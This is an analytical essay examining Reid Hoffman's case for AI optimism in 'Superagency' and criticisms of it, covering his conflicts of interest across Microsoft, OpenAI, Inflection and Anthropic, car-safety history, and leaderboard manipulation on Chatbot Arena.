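# Criticisms of Reid Hoffman's AI Optimism and Conflicts of Interest

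## What Reid Hoffman argues about AI

Reid Hoffman is an American entrepreneur and investor who co-founded the professional network LinkedIn and, in 2022, the company Inflection AI. He joined Microsoft's board in 2017, after Microsoft bought LinkedIn, and sat on the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, from 2019 to early 2023. He is a leading public advocate of techno-optimism, the view that new technology, on balance and over time, improves human life, so societies should encourage its development. He applies this view to AI most fully in *Superagency: What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future*, written with the technology journalist Greg Beato and published in January 2025. The book's introduction, also published separately as Hoffman's *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, outlines the argument.

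### Superagency and the four camps

Hoffman uses "agency" to mean people's ability to make choices and influence their own lives. He thinks most fears about AI are fears of losing it. In his Isaiah Berlin lecture of December 2024, which The Times printed in edited form as *Don't fear AI* (2024), he interprets the worry about jobs as a worry about whether people will be able to support themselves and do things they find meaningful. He sees disinformation as raising a similar question about whom to trust when making a decision.

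"Superagency" is his word for the opposite outcome. He says in the lecture that it happens when large numbers of people get a powerful general-purpose technology and are free to use it as they wish. Each person gains new abilities and also benefits from the abilities others gain. His standard example is the car, which let doctors make more house calls over a wider territory, so patients benefited even if they never drove. *Superagency* argues that once enough people use AI to do more, the effects "compound through society" and reach even those who do not use it.

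Hoffman sorts people in the AI debate into four camps. Doomers fear that a superintelligent system could destroy humanity, and want to stop AI. Gloomers think AI is inevitable and will go badly, bringing lost jobs, disinformation and biased systems; many of them see talk of extinction as a distraction from those nearer harms. Zoomers expect the gains to far outweigh the risks and want to develop AI at full speed. Bloomers are cautious optimists, and Hoffman counts himself among them. After he visited Wharton in January 2025, the business school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, described Bloomers as driving forward while tapping the brakes.

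He explained the label a few days later at the Council on Foreign Relations, in *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025). He said acceleration is good because the benefits are large and people are suffering without them, but developers should be "smart about risks" as they go. He said the transition itself was the risk that worried him most. Modern science and medicine would be impossible without the printing press, yet Europe went through nearly a century of religious war after it arrived, and he would like societies to manage the next change better.

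### The argument from history

The book begins with past fears about new technologies. Hoffman recalls that fifteenth-century critics expected the printing press to spread heresy and misinformation and to weaken the clergy. People also resisted the power loom, sometimes violently. They thought the telephone would replace visits in person, and they blamed the car for bachelors who saved for a Model T instead of marrying. In 1961 Time magazine reported that labor experts expected automation to keep enlarging a class of "permanently unemployed" unless business, unions and government intervened. By the mid-1960s congressional subcommittees were holding regular hearings on how mainframe computers might affect privacy and free will.

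Hoffman argues that these fears were exaggerated, and he points to what happened next. When he wrote, American unemployment was lower than in 1961, and in his view the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone had brought individualism and self-determination. He also argues that humanism and technology belong together, because tools from language onwards have enlarged what it means to be human.

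Hoffman acknowledges that new technologies can take some freedoms away. He told Fortune's Sharon Goldman (2025), in *Reid Hoffman's new book touts humanity's "superagency" over AI*, that the car reduced people's freedom to ride a horse down the street but increased their freedom to travel farther. In his lecture, he argues that people living through such a change notice the loss much more readily than the gain because their idea of freedom rests on what earlier technologies made possible, so a new one looks like a threat to it. The book asks readers to imagine an England in which the Luddites, the textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, had won. In this scenario, England soon falls behind neighbors that enjoy the advantages of modern life, including workers' rights.

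In the introduction, Hoffman acknowledges the objection that AI is different because it already simulates core parts of human intelligence and many researchers expect it to act with full autonomy before long, perhaps in ways that do not match human intentions. He replies that pessimists and optimists have both been poor at predicting where a technology would lead. The mass unemployment predicted in 1961 never arrived, and neither did the flying cars of *The Jetsons*. He would therefore trust neither group to plan for AI in advance.

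### From uncertainty to iterative deployment

Hoffman accepts that the future is unforeseeable but argues against waiting, because groups, companies and countries compete, and each is good at presenting its own interest as the common good. In his view, getting one country to ban or contain a technology is hard, and getting the whole world to do so is harder. The more powerful the technology, the more each party has to gain by defecting. He thinks that if a technology can exist, somebody will build it, so the sensible course is to "steer toward a better" future whose existence makes the bad ones harder to reach.

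Goldman suggested to Hoffman that humanity could still decide how much disruption to accept. Hoffman replied that he had never seen that happen. He argued that people have a right to build and offer a product, others have a right to adopt it, and the market generally decides, although he acknowledged that cigarettes and opioids are harder cases.

Hoffman wants to steer by a "techno-humanist compass", a standing preference for whatever increases individual and collective agency, without fixing the route in advance. He pairs this with iterative deployment, a term he takes from OpenAI, in which a developer releases a technology to the public in steps and corrects its faults as use reveals them. According to Shortform's summary of the book, Hoffman and Beato say developers should start with limited groups of users, set measures of success and failure beforehand, keep people overseeing the process,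 and be ready to change or withdraw a system that causes trouble. Their example is ChatGPT, whose early versions produced false information and responded badly to certain prompts. They argue that only large-scale use could reveal these problems, and that the same users found applications its makers had not thought of.

Hoffman also sees public release as a way to build trust. People who have used ChatGPT to adapt a CV, teach a child fractions or make sense of a parent's diagnosis know from experience what it is good for. In the lecture, he argues that they will be readier to accept AI in public services than people on whom government experts have imposed it. He compares ChatGPT to a navigation app, calling it an "informational GPS". The driver chooses the destination, and the app suggests turns and recalculates when the driver goes another way.

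### "Innovation Is Safety"

Iterative deployment requires that the law let developers release products. For this, Hoffman and Beato rely on permissionless innovation, the principle that developers may release new products without prior approval, with rules following once harms appear. Adam Thierer used the phrase before them in *Permissionless Innovation*, which contrasts it with the "precautionary principle", under which innovators must first get approval from public officials. The book argues that precaution leads to fewer services, higher prices and slower growth. An unfavorable Kirkus review of *Superagency* names permissionless innovation among the main ideas the book promotes, along with iterative development and a tolerance for risk.

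Hoffman and Beato (2025) put the argument in its boldest form in the title of the sixth of *Superagency*'s eleven chapters, "Innovation is Safety". *Superagency* argues that speed and safety rise together, whereas most people assume that a society must give up some speed to become safer. In an interview that the podcast hosts Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman (2025) wrote up for Bankless, Reid Hoffman again uses the car as his example. He says that engineers invented seat belts and anti-lock brakes after people had driven, crashed and shown where the dangers lay, not by holding cars back.

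Two more arguments support the chapter's title. Delaying AI harms people it would have helped, such as patients who needed a better drug or a child who needed a tutor, and debates about what could go wrong tend to overlook them. Restricting AI may also move the danger elsewhere. Shortform reports the book's argument that heavy rules would shift development to organizations and countries that care less about safety and human rights, while only the largest companies at home could afford to comply.

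### Testing and competition as a form of regulation

If rules come only after AI systems are released, something else has to keep developers careful until then, and Hoffman's book proposes testing. Developers already measure their systems against benchmarks, standardized tests that let anyone compare models, and Hoffman proposes benchmarking as a first step before legislators draft new laws. According to a SoBrief summary of the chapter "Testing, Testing, 1, 2, [infinity]", third parties create the tests, the results make developers more accountable, and development turns into a "communal Olympics". A public ranking gives a company a reason to keep improving that a legal minimum does not, because a rival can always overtake it. Competition for customers is also supposed to keep developers careful, since a company with a poor safety record loses credibility and market share.

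At the Council on Foreign Relations, Hoffman suggested that a regulator should say which harm it wants to prevent, decide how to measure it, and let companies choose the method. He gave the example of terrorist videos on social media. He would charge a platform according to how many people saw the video, rather than order a fifteen-minute delay on all uploads, as a lawmaker might. The platform would owe little for a single showing, a fee once 10,000 people had watched, and a larger fee at 100,000. It would then put its engineers to work on the problem to avoid paying.

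Hoffman also suggests borrowing from corporate accounting, where auditors already have to vouch for a company's books. Auditors could similarly check that AI developers are keeping their safety promises. The findings might stay private as long as the government could inspect them. He also wants every developer to have a safety plan and a security plan, and to be able to tell officials which bad outcomes it tests for and what it has learned.

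### Medicine, tutoring and mental health

Hoffman told the Council that he had "line of sight" to a medical assistant on every smartphone that would be better than today's average general practitioner and cost less than $5 an hour to run. He did not think it would put doctors out of work. Many people have no doctor, and few can reach one at eleven on a Friday night. The day before the book came out, he launched Manas AI, a company he founded with the physician and author Siddhartha Mukherjee to find cancer drugs. They had examined each step of drug discovery for places where AI could make finding and evaluating candidates at least ten times faster.

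On education, the book asks what would happen if every child had an AI tutor "as smart as Leonardo da Vinci and as empathetic as Big Bird". The lecture argues that the whole class gets a better education when teachers use AI to tailor lessons. This is a clear example of superagency, since the pupils benefit from a tool that someone else uses.

Hoffman and Beato discuss mental health at greater length, beginning, according to a Blinkist summary, with a controversy over Koko, a messaging platform for people in emotional distress. In early 2023, the developer Rob Morris set off a public outcry by adding AI to Koko to help compose supportive messages. Hoffman and Beato see promise in this use of AI. According to an unsigned summary at PrometheusRoot, they cite a severe shortage of therapists in the United States and a published study in which physicians rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathetic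 than those of human doctors. From this they infer that readily available AI could also make people kinder to one another.

### Where he parts from the accelerationists

Zoomers would agree with much of this. In an Associated Press interview published by Fortune (2025), Hoffman said he agreed with Donald Trump's Silicon Valley supporters about easing technology regulation. He has told European politicians that they are trying to referee a World Cup match between the United States and China, and that the referee never wins.

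But he disagrees on several points of policy with the full accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible with minimal oversight. He called President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump's new administration was then rolling back, "very well developed", and singled out for praise its security plans and its red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find weaknesses. He wants early and firm protection against the worst misuse, by rogue states, terrorists and criminals who might take down a power grid. He also supports compulsion in his favorite example, the car industry, telling the Council that the government was right to insist on seat belts when carmakers resisted them.

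The sharpest difference concerns open weights, the publication of a model's internal parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. Hoffman spent eleven years on the board of Mozilla, which makes the open-source browser Firefox, and calls himself a massive advocate of open source. He argues that outsiders can read the code of ordinary open-source software and make it safer, but that published weights give them little to analyze, and that a malicious user can retrain the model to advise on making anthrax. He therefore wants caution and evaluation before release. He acknowledged to Goldman that open models help research institutions, and said that data on how easily criminals could retrain them were still missing.

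He is also less cheerful than a zoomer about the transition to a better future, which he told Goldman would be "painful" whatever anyone did. In the Berlin lecture he worries about "perfect control", where cameras and software enforce every rule every time, even those against jaywalking and letting dogs off the leash. He cites the owner of Madison Square Garden, which has used facial recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing it. He would find a society that worked this way throughout intolerable, even though the laws being enforced already exist.

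### Favorable reception

*Superagency* became a New York Times bestseller. David Shaywitz's *Bidding Farewell To Dystopia* (2025), in the Wall Street Journal, discusses the book's account of technologies that first unnerved people and then changed the world for the better. It describes the book as an attempt to reset a "reflexively pessimistic" way of thinking about AI.

Several of the people who endorsed Hoffman and Beato's book work with Hoffman. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote that he "brilliantly" assesses challenges and presents solutions, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called the book important. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Hoffman for his help as a board member, investor and adviser and praised the book's vision. Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs the Stanford institute for human-centered AI whose advisory council Hoffman chairs, called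 it essential. Bill Gates called it an essential "lens" on how AI could address global problems. Anne-Marie Slaughter, who runs the think tank New America, where Hoffman is on the board, said that parts of the book would surprise readers who expected predictable Silicon Valley optimism. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called it fascinating and said he disagreed with some of its main arguments but hoped they were right.

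## Hoffman's financial stakes and the charge of motivated reasoning

Hoffman promotes a technology in which he has invested for years. Fortune estimated his wealth at $2.6 billion in January 2025. His main roles and investments in AI are as follows.

| Date | Company | Role or stake |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2009 | Greylock, a venture capital firm | General partner until 2023, partner since then |
| From 2015 | OpenAI | Helped found it as a nonprofit; early investor |
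| 2017 to December 2026 | Microsoft | Director |
| March 2018 (2019 in some accounts) to March 2023 | OpenAI | Director |
| Since 2022 | Inflection AI | Co-founder and investor; still a director in late 2024 |
| Since January 2025 | Manas AI | Co-founder |
| Disclosed October 2025 | Anthropic | Investor, through Greylock |

Hoffman told Microsoft on June 2, 2026 that he would not stand for re-election to its board. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026) says his decision did not result from any disagreement with management. He remains a director until the shareholders' meeting, which is scheduled for December 8 according to Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* (2026) page. In a video quoted in Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman to Leave Microsoft's Board* (2026), he said he needed to "get back to founder mode" at Manas.

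Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting* for 2024 also lists him as a director of Aurora Innovation, which develops self-driving trucks, and Joby Aviation, which builds electric air taxis. Microsoft requires its directors to hold shares worth at least three times their annual retainer. The retainer was then $360,000, so he had to own at least $1.08 million of Microsoft stock.

### Divided duty

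A company's directors must act in its interest. They have a conflict of interest when a stake in another company, or a duty to it, could influence their decisions. Meyer (2023) investigated this problem for Fortune in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*. Microsoft was building its AI business around Copilot, an assistant that ran on OpenAI's models. Inflection offered a rival assistant called Pi and was developing models to compete with OpenAI's. Hoffman had also joined the board of Tome, a Greylock investment whose presentation tool competed with Microsoft's PowerPoint.

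Nell Minow, a corporate governance specialist at ValueEdge Advisors, told Meyer that directors in this position each had to decide which company came first and give the other seat to someone independent. Charles Elson, who founded a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, told Meyer, "You cannot compete with the company on whose board you sit."

Douglas Chia, of Rutgers Law School, said that a director with a conflict usually discloses it, the board discusses it, and the director keeps both roles but leaves the room when the matter comes up and does not vote on it. He acknowledged the objection that such a director still has confidential information about both companies. Minow thought recusal would not work here because AI affects "every aspect of operations and strategy". Her point is hard to answer in Microsoft's case. Recusal suits an occasional conflict, such as a contract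 with a director's other company, but a Microsoft director who left for every discussion of AI would miss much of the board's work.

David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, argued for tolerating these overlaps. Companies often invite such people onto their boards for their knowledge of what is happening across the industry. California also restricts noncompete agreements, in the belief that everyone gains when knowledge moves between companies. Berger acknowledged that the custom increases the risk of monopolies and bubbles. Hoffman and Microsoft did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

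A shareholder raised a related question at Microsoft's shareholders' meeting a year later. Sandra Peterson, the company's lead independent director, said that Microsoft checks every year that its directors comply with the legal ban on certain competitors sharing directors (Microsoft, 2024). She added that serving on several boards can give a director new ideas. But the shareholder had asked about public companies, and Inflection was private.

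Microsoft's shareholders have shown little concern, re-electing Hoffman in December 2025 with 99.07% of the vote (Microsoft, 2025). This is weak evidence that the conflict was harmless, because Chia had told Meyer that shareholders very rarely vote a director out, and Berger had said the issue was not generally at the top of their minds.

### Leaving OpenAI's board

Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023. In a post quoted by NECN, he said that he wanted to invest in companies that used OpenAI's software, and that his board seat might appear to give them an advantage. Stepping down, he wrote, would "proactively put to rest any downstream potential issues". Meyer noted that the post also mentioned Inflection.

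Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) gave another account eight months later. People familiar with the situation said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Hoffman to leave and was adamant about it. One of them said Hoffman had played down his role at Inflection, telling people the company existed largely to help his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Hoffman declined to comment.

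Both accounts could be true, because Altman may have insisted that Hoffman leave and Hoffman may also have seen good reasons to go. But if Semafor's sources are right, the resignation is weaker evidence that Hoffman is willing to deal with his own conflicts of interest. He also kept his seat on Microsoft's board, although Inflection competed with Microsoft too.

Semafor's reporter thought Hoffman had a reasonable case for staying on OpenAI's board. Hoffman did not run Inflection day to day, and its failure would not have materially affected his wealth or reputation, so he had little incentive to leak OpenAI's secrets or sabotage the company. An experienced director might also have helped OpenAI through the crisis of November 2023, when a depleted board dismissed Altman.

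### The interlocking-directorate claim

In November 2024, Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI, added Hoffman and Microsoft to his lawsuit against OpenAI. One of his claims challenged Hoffman's double role as an interlocking directorate, in which one person serves as a director or officer of two competing companies. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law, restricts this.

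Hoffman had sat on both boards for several years, during which Microsoft began investing billions of dollars in OpenAI. *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX 'isn't an AI company'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) credits him with helping to broker trust between the two companies early in their partnership. This is the kind of benefit Berger had in mind. Serving on both boards also gave Hoffman a duty to both sides of a very large deal.

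Meyer wrote that Section 8 covers only publicly traded companies, which would have exempted OpenAI and Inflection. The statute as quoted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) has no such limit. It applies to any two competing corporations other than banks and trust companies, subject to size thresholds. At the time of the order, these were about $48.6 million in capital, surplus and undivided profits, and about $4.9 million in competing sales. Inflection had raised far more than the capital threshold, though its sales may have been too small.

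In January 2025 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce US antitrust law, supported part of Musk's argument. According to the Bloomberg reporters Metz and Nylen, the agencies argued in their filing that overlapping directors can harm competition even after they resign. A defendant who stops illegal conduct must still show that it is "absolutely clear" the conduct will not recur. The agencies took no position on whether OpenAI could restructure as a for-profit company, which was the main subject of the lawsuit. OpenAI maintained that Hoffman's time on the board had not broken antitrust law.

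Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim on March 4, 2025 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring it. The precedents they relied on prevent defendants from escaping a case by stopping the disputed conduct after being sued, but Hoffman had resigned a year and a half before Musk asked for the injunction. With no current overlap for the court to end, the plaintiffs needed to show that it was likely to return. They offered articles and interviews suggesting that Hoffman had been unhappy to leave, which the judge found insufficient.

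She therefore never decided whether Microsoft and OpenAI were competitors in the relevant sense, or whether Hoffman's service on both boards had been lawful. The trial of Musk's remaining claims did not settle either question. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that an advisory jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims.

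### The Microsoft-Inflection deal

Critics also say Hoffman has gained from deals between companies he helps to oversee. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of Inflection's staff, and licensed Inflection's technology in a deal reportedly worth $650 million. Inflection continued as a separate company serving businesses, and Hoffman stayed on its board.

Bloomberg Law's *Inside Startup Inflection AI's 2024 Decision to Join Microsoft* (2025) describes Hoffman and Suleyman meeting in the fall of 2023 to discuss Inflection's uncertain future. According to Daily Maverick, Suleyman said at the time of the Microsoft deal that the company had not found an effective business model.

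Its investors nonetheless made a profit. Siegler, a technology writer, quotes figures that The Information obtained from a person involved in the deal. Investors in the first major round, which raised $225 million from Greylock and others, would receive 1.5 times their money. Those in the $1.3 billion round of 2023, which Hoffman helped lead, would receive 1.1 times theirs. The combined profit would be about $240 million. Hoffman's own share is not public, but Microsoft disclosed that Greylock and Reprogrammed Interchange, an investment vehicle of his, each held less than 10% of Inflection.

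Hoffman wrote on LinkedIn that "all of Inflection's investors will have a good outcome today" and that he expected further gains. In a longer extract quoted by Siegler, he thanked Greylock for its early support. Om Malik (om.co, 2024) found this language unusual because neither company's announcement had given financial details. Robison (2024), in *Why Microsoft's surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection is the most...*, pointed out that Hoffman would no doubt have had to recuse himself from an acquisition. Because the deal was not formally an acquisition, she asked how it had come about and on what terms.

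In its 2024 notice to shareholders, Microsoft stated that Hoffman took no part in the portions of board or committee meetings that reviewed and approved the transaction. It also judged him an independent director. This is a substantial reply to the suggestion that he voted himself a payment, but it does not cover any conversations he may have had with Microsoft's executives before the board met.

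Regulators examined the deal's effect on competition. According to the Benton Institute's *FTC Opens Antitrust Probe of Microsoft AI Deal*, the FTC investigated whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid an antitrust review. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an inquiry in July 2024 and cleared the deal that September. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) concluded that hiring the team and licensing the technology amounted to a merger situation but had no realistic prospect of substantially reducing competition. The clearance does not settle whether Microsoft's shareholders paid a fair price, the question Hoffman's position raises.

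### Anthropic and the missing disclosure

A similar dispute arose over Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On October 20, 2025, Hoffman wrote on X that Greylock was an investor in the company, which he called "one of the good guys". Four weeks later, Microsoft pledged to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing.

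In *Does Reid Hoffman Have an Undisclosed Conflict of Interest in Microsoft's Anthropic Defense?* (March 2026), the National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative shareholder group, objected to Microsoft's disclosures about Hoffman. Microsoft had described his connection to Inflection, and his recusal, in at least six consecutive financial reports. But NLPC found no mention of Hoffman or Anthropic in the related-party disclosures for the quarter in which the Anthropic deal was announced. By the time NLPC objected, Microsoft was also supporting Anthropic in court against the Pentagon, which had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. NLPC said it was not publicly known whether Hoffman had recused himself.

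The group is not a neutral critic. GeekWire (2026) reports that it opposed Hoffman's re-election three years running, partly because of his political activities. Its argument also omits the size of Greylock's stake, which matters because a disclosure duty may depend on how much Hoffman stood to gain. Still, Microsoft had reported a holding of under 10% in a much smaller company, so the different treatment needs an explanation.

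### The call to replace Lina Khan

In July 2024, a month after news of the FTC's Inflection investigation, Hoffman called for the agency's chair, Lina Khan, to be replaced. He was a prominent Democratic donor, and a Democratic president had appointed her. The obvious objection is that a donor was using his political standing against an official whose agency was examining a deal he had profited from. By January 2025, according to Metz and Nylen, the FTC was also investigating board overlaps that involved Hoffman himself.

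His position fits his stated principles. Someone who wants developers to release products without prior approval could easily dislike strict merger enforcement, whatever he owned. But he was asking for a change at an agency with open inquiries into his own affairs, so an observer cannot separate his principles from his interests. Fortune (2025) reported that after Khan was replaced, the FTC's broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft passed to her successor, Andrew Ferguson, who called scrutiny of the technology sector his highest priority.

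### Do his investments shape his views?

The broadest accusation is that motivated reasoning shapes Hoffman's judgment about AI. Motivated reasoning means reaching a conclusion because one wants it to be true, often without noticing. An honest person can do this, so proof of Hoffman's sincerity would not refute the charge.

Lichtenberg makes the accusation in his report on a June 2026 podcast interview. Hoffman had said of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which he invests in, that there was "a lot of room for both of them to win incredibly". He also thought that Cursor, a coding tool that Musk's company SpaceX was buying, had passed its peak. Lichtenberg remarked that Hoffman had a vested interest in each of these positions. Wharton Magazine raises a milder doubt, observing that Hoffman's description of himself as a cautious "bloomer" seems at odds with founding companies such as Inflection.

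Having a motive to make a claim does not make the claim false. In the same interview, Hoffman called xAI "a complete train wreck". He had strong reasons to disparage the company, since it competes with companies he has invested in and was a plaintiff in the lawsuit against him. But readers can judge the claim on facts that don't depend on his motives. Lichtenberg also reports that all eleven of xAI's original co-founders had left by May 2026, and that its models had drawn persistent criticism for trailing competitors.

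A speaker's motive matters more when readers have to take the speaker's word. Praise from someone with a financial stake deserves some weight, but less than praise from a neutral expert. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader gives a technology a 50% chance of success. A neutral expert would praise it 80% of the time if it were going to succeed and 20% of the time if it were going to fail, so the expert's praise should raise the reader's estimate to 80%. An investor might praise it 90% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, so the investor's praise should raise the estimate only to 60%.

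Anyone can check the history of the printing press and the car that Hoffman uses in his case for AI, or ask whether those comparisons suit AI. His statement that he has "line of sight" to a cheap medical assistant better than the average doctor depends much more on trust in what he has seen as an insider. He also now has his own company in medicine, Manas. Lichtenberg reports that its pitch deck describes it as "an AI drug discovery factory for creating monopolies", while Hoffman's public argument about medicine focuses on patients. Hoffman notes that creating such monopolies is legal, because drug patents are monopolies by design.

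One possible defense is that Hoffman invests according to his beliefs. The dates give this some support, since he helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, four years before it created a for-profit arm. He evidently thought AI was important before it offered him an obvious return, but that does not establish that he already favored releasing it quickly and regulating it lightly. OpenAI's founding purpose was to ensure that advanced AI would be safe and benefit humanity, and people with very different views on policy supported that purpose. The lecture, interviews and book in which Hoffman makes his present case all date from after he co-founded Inflection.

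Hoffman has often been open about his interests. The Financial Times identified him as a co-founder of Inflection when it published *We must shape the AI tools that will in turn shape us* (Hoffman, 2023). He announced Greylock's stake in Anthropic himself, in the same post that praised the company. These disclosures let readers discount what he says, but they do not correct a bias he may not notice.

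Better evidence would come from cases where he argued against his own interests, but these are harder to find. He praised President Biden's executive order on AI, which imposed safety requirements on developers like those he backs. He also wants caution before anyone publishes a model's weights. He argues that criminals could retrain such models, and he may well be right, but withholding weights would also protect OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, from free competitors. His criticism of data-center deals in 2026 is a more promising example, because the companies he has backed depend on data centers.

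His investment in Anthropic complicates the charge. Anthropic warns of AI's dangers while building it, and according to Lichtenberg it had flagged security concerns about the models that the US government forced it to withdraw in June 2026. Someone can therefore invest in AI without being optimistic about its risks. A stake does give an investor a reason to want development to continue, especially at the companies he partly owns. Hoffman's financial interest bears most directly on his opposition to pauses and prior approval, and much less on his belief that the technology will eventually do good.

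## The charge that he plays down present harms

Several reviewers found Hoffman's argument weakest on the harm that AI and earlier digital technologies have already done.

### Hostile reviews

The Kirkus review of *Superagency* calls the book largely "sophomoric" and accuses it of hyperbole, hasty generalization and false dichotomies. The reviewer's main example is a passage where Hoffman and Beato say that laws against robbery only make muggings less likely, and that rules for AI could not remove all risk either. The reviewer objects that street crime and language models pose very different problems. Hoffman and Beato are right that rules cannot remove all risk, but few people who want AI regulated expect regulation to do so.

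The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are much harsher in their podcast episode *The Anti-Bookclub Tackles 'Superagency'* (2025). They suppose that Hoffman would call them gloomers, and complain that he misdescribes what gloomers want. Bender says the choice was never between permissionless innovation and a ban on anything not yet proved completely safe. This criticism applies more to the book's rhetoric than to Hoffman's policies, since he supports compulsory seat belts, safety plans and outside auditors, which all lie between those extremes.

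They also point to people who never chose to use AI. Hoffman and Beato contrast facial recognition, which acts on people, with ChatGPT, which they say works "with you and for you". Hanna answers that generative AI still acts on people in many situations, and Bender adds that software can affect people when somebody else uses it. For example, a job applicant who has never opened a chatbot may still lose an interview because an employer used one to sort résumés. This is a serious problem for iterative deployment, because users may not notice harm to someone else and may have little reason to report it.

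Hanna also objects to the suggestion, in the book's story of a Luddite England, that industrial countries would have developed workers' rights anyway. Factories may have made such rights economically possible, but she replies that workers had to win them through long struggles in which some died.

People Matters' *Is AI expanding human agency or outsourcing it?* praises how *Superagency* places AI in the history of invention. But it says Hoffman and Beato avoid any meaningful discussion of social media's recent record, including loneliness, compulsive use and platforms that exploit human psychology for profit. It also finds little analysis of how AI might concentrate wealth and power. The book may say more about this than the review suggests. According to Joachim Kehr's review, the book observes that American output per person has almost doubled since 1980 while median household income has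 lagged far behind. The wording matches a 2023 essay by Ted Chiang, a writer critical of AI, so Hoffman and Beato are probably quoting him.

Hoffman generally replies that public debate already leans toward the harms. The investor's blog post *Reid Hoffman's Superagency* (2025) quotes him telling TechCrunch that everyone "focuses way too much on what could go wrong". He told the Guardian, in remarks quoted by eWeek, that steering toward a good future does not mean ignoring the bad ones. That explains why the book dwells on benefits, but its history of technologies that people feared too much should have included social media, because many of the fears about it came after the enthusiasm. In September 2026 Hoffman wrote that new technology can do real harm, and told doubters to ask any parent whose child had struggled with the effects of social media on mental health.

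### Cars and regulation

The history of the car is one test of Hoffman's claim that innovation brings safety. In a mixed review in Asia Times, Urban Lehner retells the book's story of early motorists who broke wrists, arms and jaws while cranking their engines by hand. Charles Kettering invented an electric starter in 1911, Cadillac offered it the following year, and it eventually became standard equipment without any law requiring it.

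The starter suits Hoffman's argument unusually well because the buyer was the person at risk, could see the danger, and also got a more convenient car. Manufacturers had less to gain from protecting pedestrians or adding equipment whose value became clear only in a crash.

Advocates of regulation prefer to start with the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which led to federal safety standards for all new cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which now sets those standards, publishes the number of road deaths per 100 million miles Americans drive.

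| Year | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|
| 1921 | 24.1 |
| 1940 | 10.9 |
| 1960 | 5.1 |
| 1966 | 5.5 |
| 1980 | 3.3 |
| 2000 | 1.5 |
| 2010 | 1.1 |
| 2023 | 1.3 |

Hoffman can point out that the rate fell by 77% in the 45 years before the law and by about 80% in the 44 years after it. Anyone who credits federal standards with all of the later fall has to explain the earlier one. His critics can answer that progress had stopped by 1960 and that the rate was rising when Congress acted. Annual deaths had also grown from about 13,000 in 1921 to about 51,000 in 1966, because people were driving much more.

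Neither period is a clean test. Before 1966, states licensed drivers, police enforced speed limits, and engineers built better roads, so the early improvement did not come from carmakers alone. After 1966, drunk-driving laws and better emergency medicine also helped.

The seat belt is more informative because it was available long before most people wore it. The agency's statistician Charles Kahane estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies had saved about 613,000 American lives since 1960, more than half of them through seat belts. Carmakers developed belts and sold them as options in the 1950s. Federal rules required them in every new car from 1968, yet only about 14% of people wore them in the early 1980s. Use rose to 86% by 2012, after states had made it compulsory. Most of the benefit therefore depended on two rounds of legislation.

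This order of events fits permissionless innovation, and Hoffman accepts the federal seat belt requirement. But that requirement came sixty years after the Model T went on sale in 1908, which shows how long rules can take to arrive. The history supports his claim that developers learn about safety by releasing products, but it gives little support to the idea that competition will spread what they learn.

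### Chatbot Arena and testing by the public

Hoffman thinks AI's flaws can be corrected faster than the car's were, because developers test their models constantly and the public can join in. He defended the premise again in December 2026, saying, "It's not by slowing down we get better predictive abilities" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Reid Hoffman predicts a 'cyber hurricane' next year*). If he is right, much depends on how good the tests are.

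Chatbot Arena is a well-known public test. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. A simple count of wins would favor models that met weak opponents, so the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that finds the set of scores that best explains all the votes. The predicted chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their scores:

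P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

Models with equal scores each have a 50% chance, and a lead of 100 points raises the leader's chance to about 64%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

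Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if no version is really better than the others. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each measured score by about 10 points (the standard deviation). The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. A company that tests one version and publishes the result gets no such advantage.

Large developers also received more of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models shared about 30%. This data helps developers train for the test. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The site had also quietly retired 205 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

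Several members of the team work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. In *Our response*, Arena's organizers dispute some of the figures, including a claim that private testing could add more than 100 points. They also put the share of open models at 40.9%, against the 8.8% they attribute to the paper. Much of that gap comes from definitions. The paper counts fully open-source models, at about 9% of the data, separately from open-weight models, at about 30%, and the two together come close to Arena's number.

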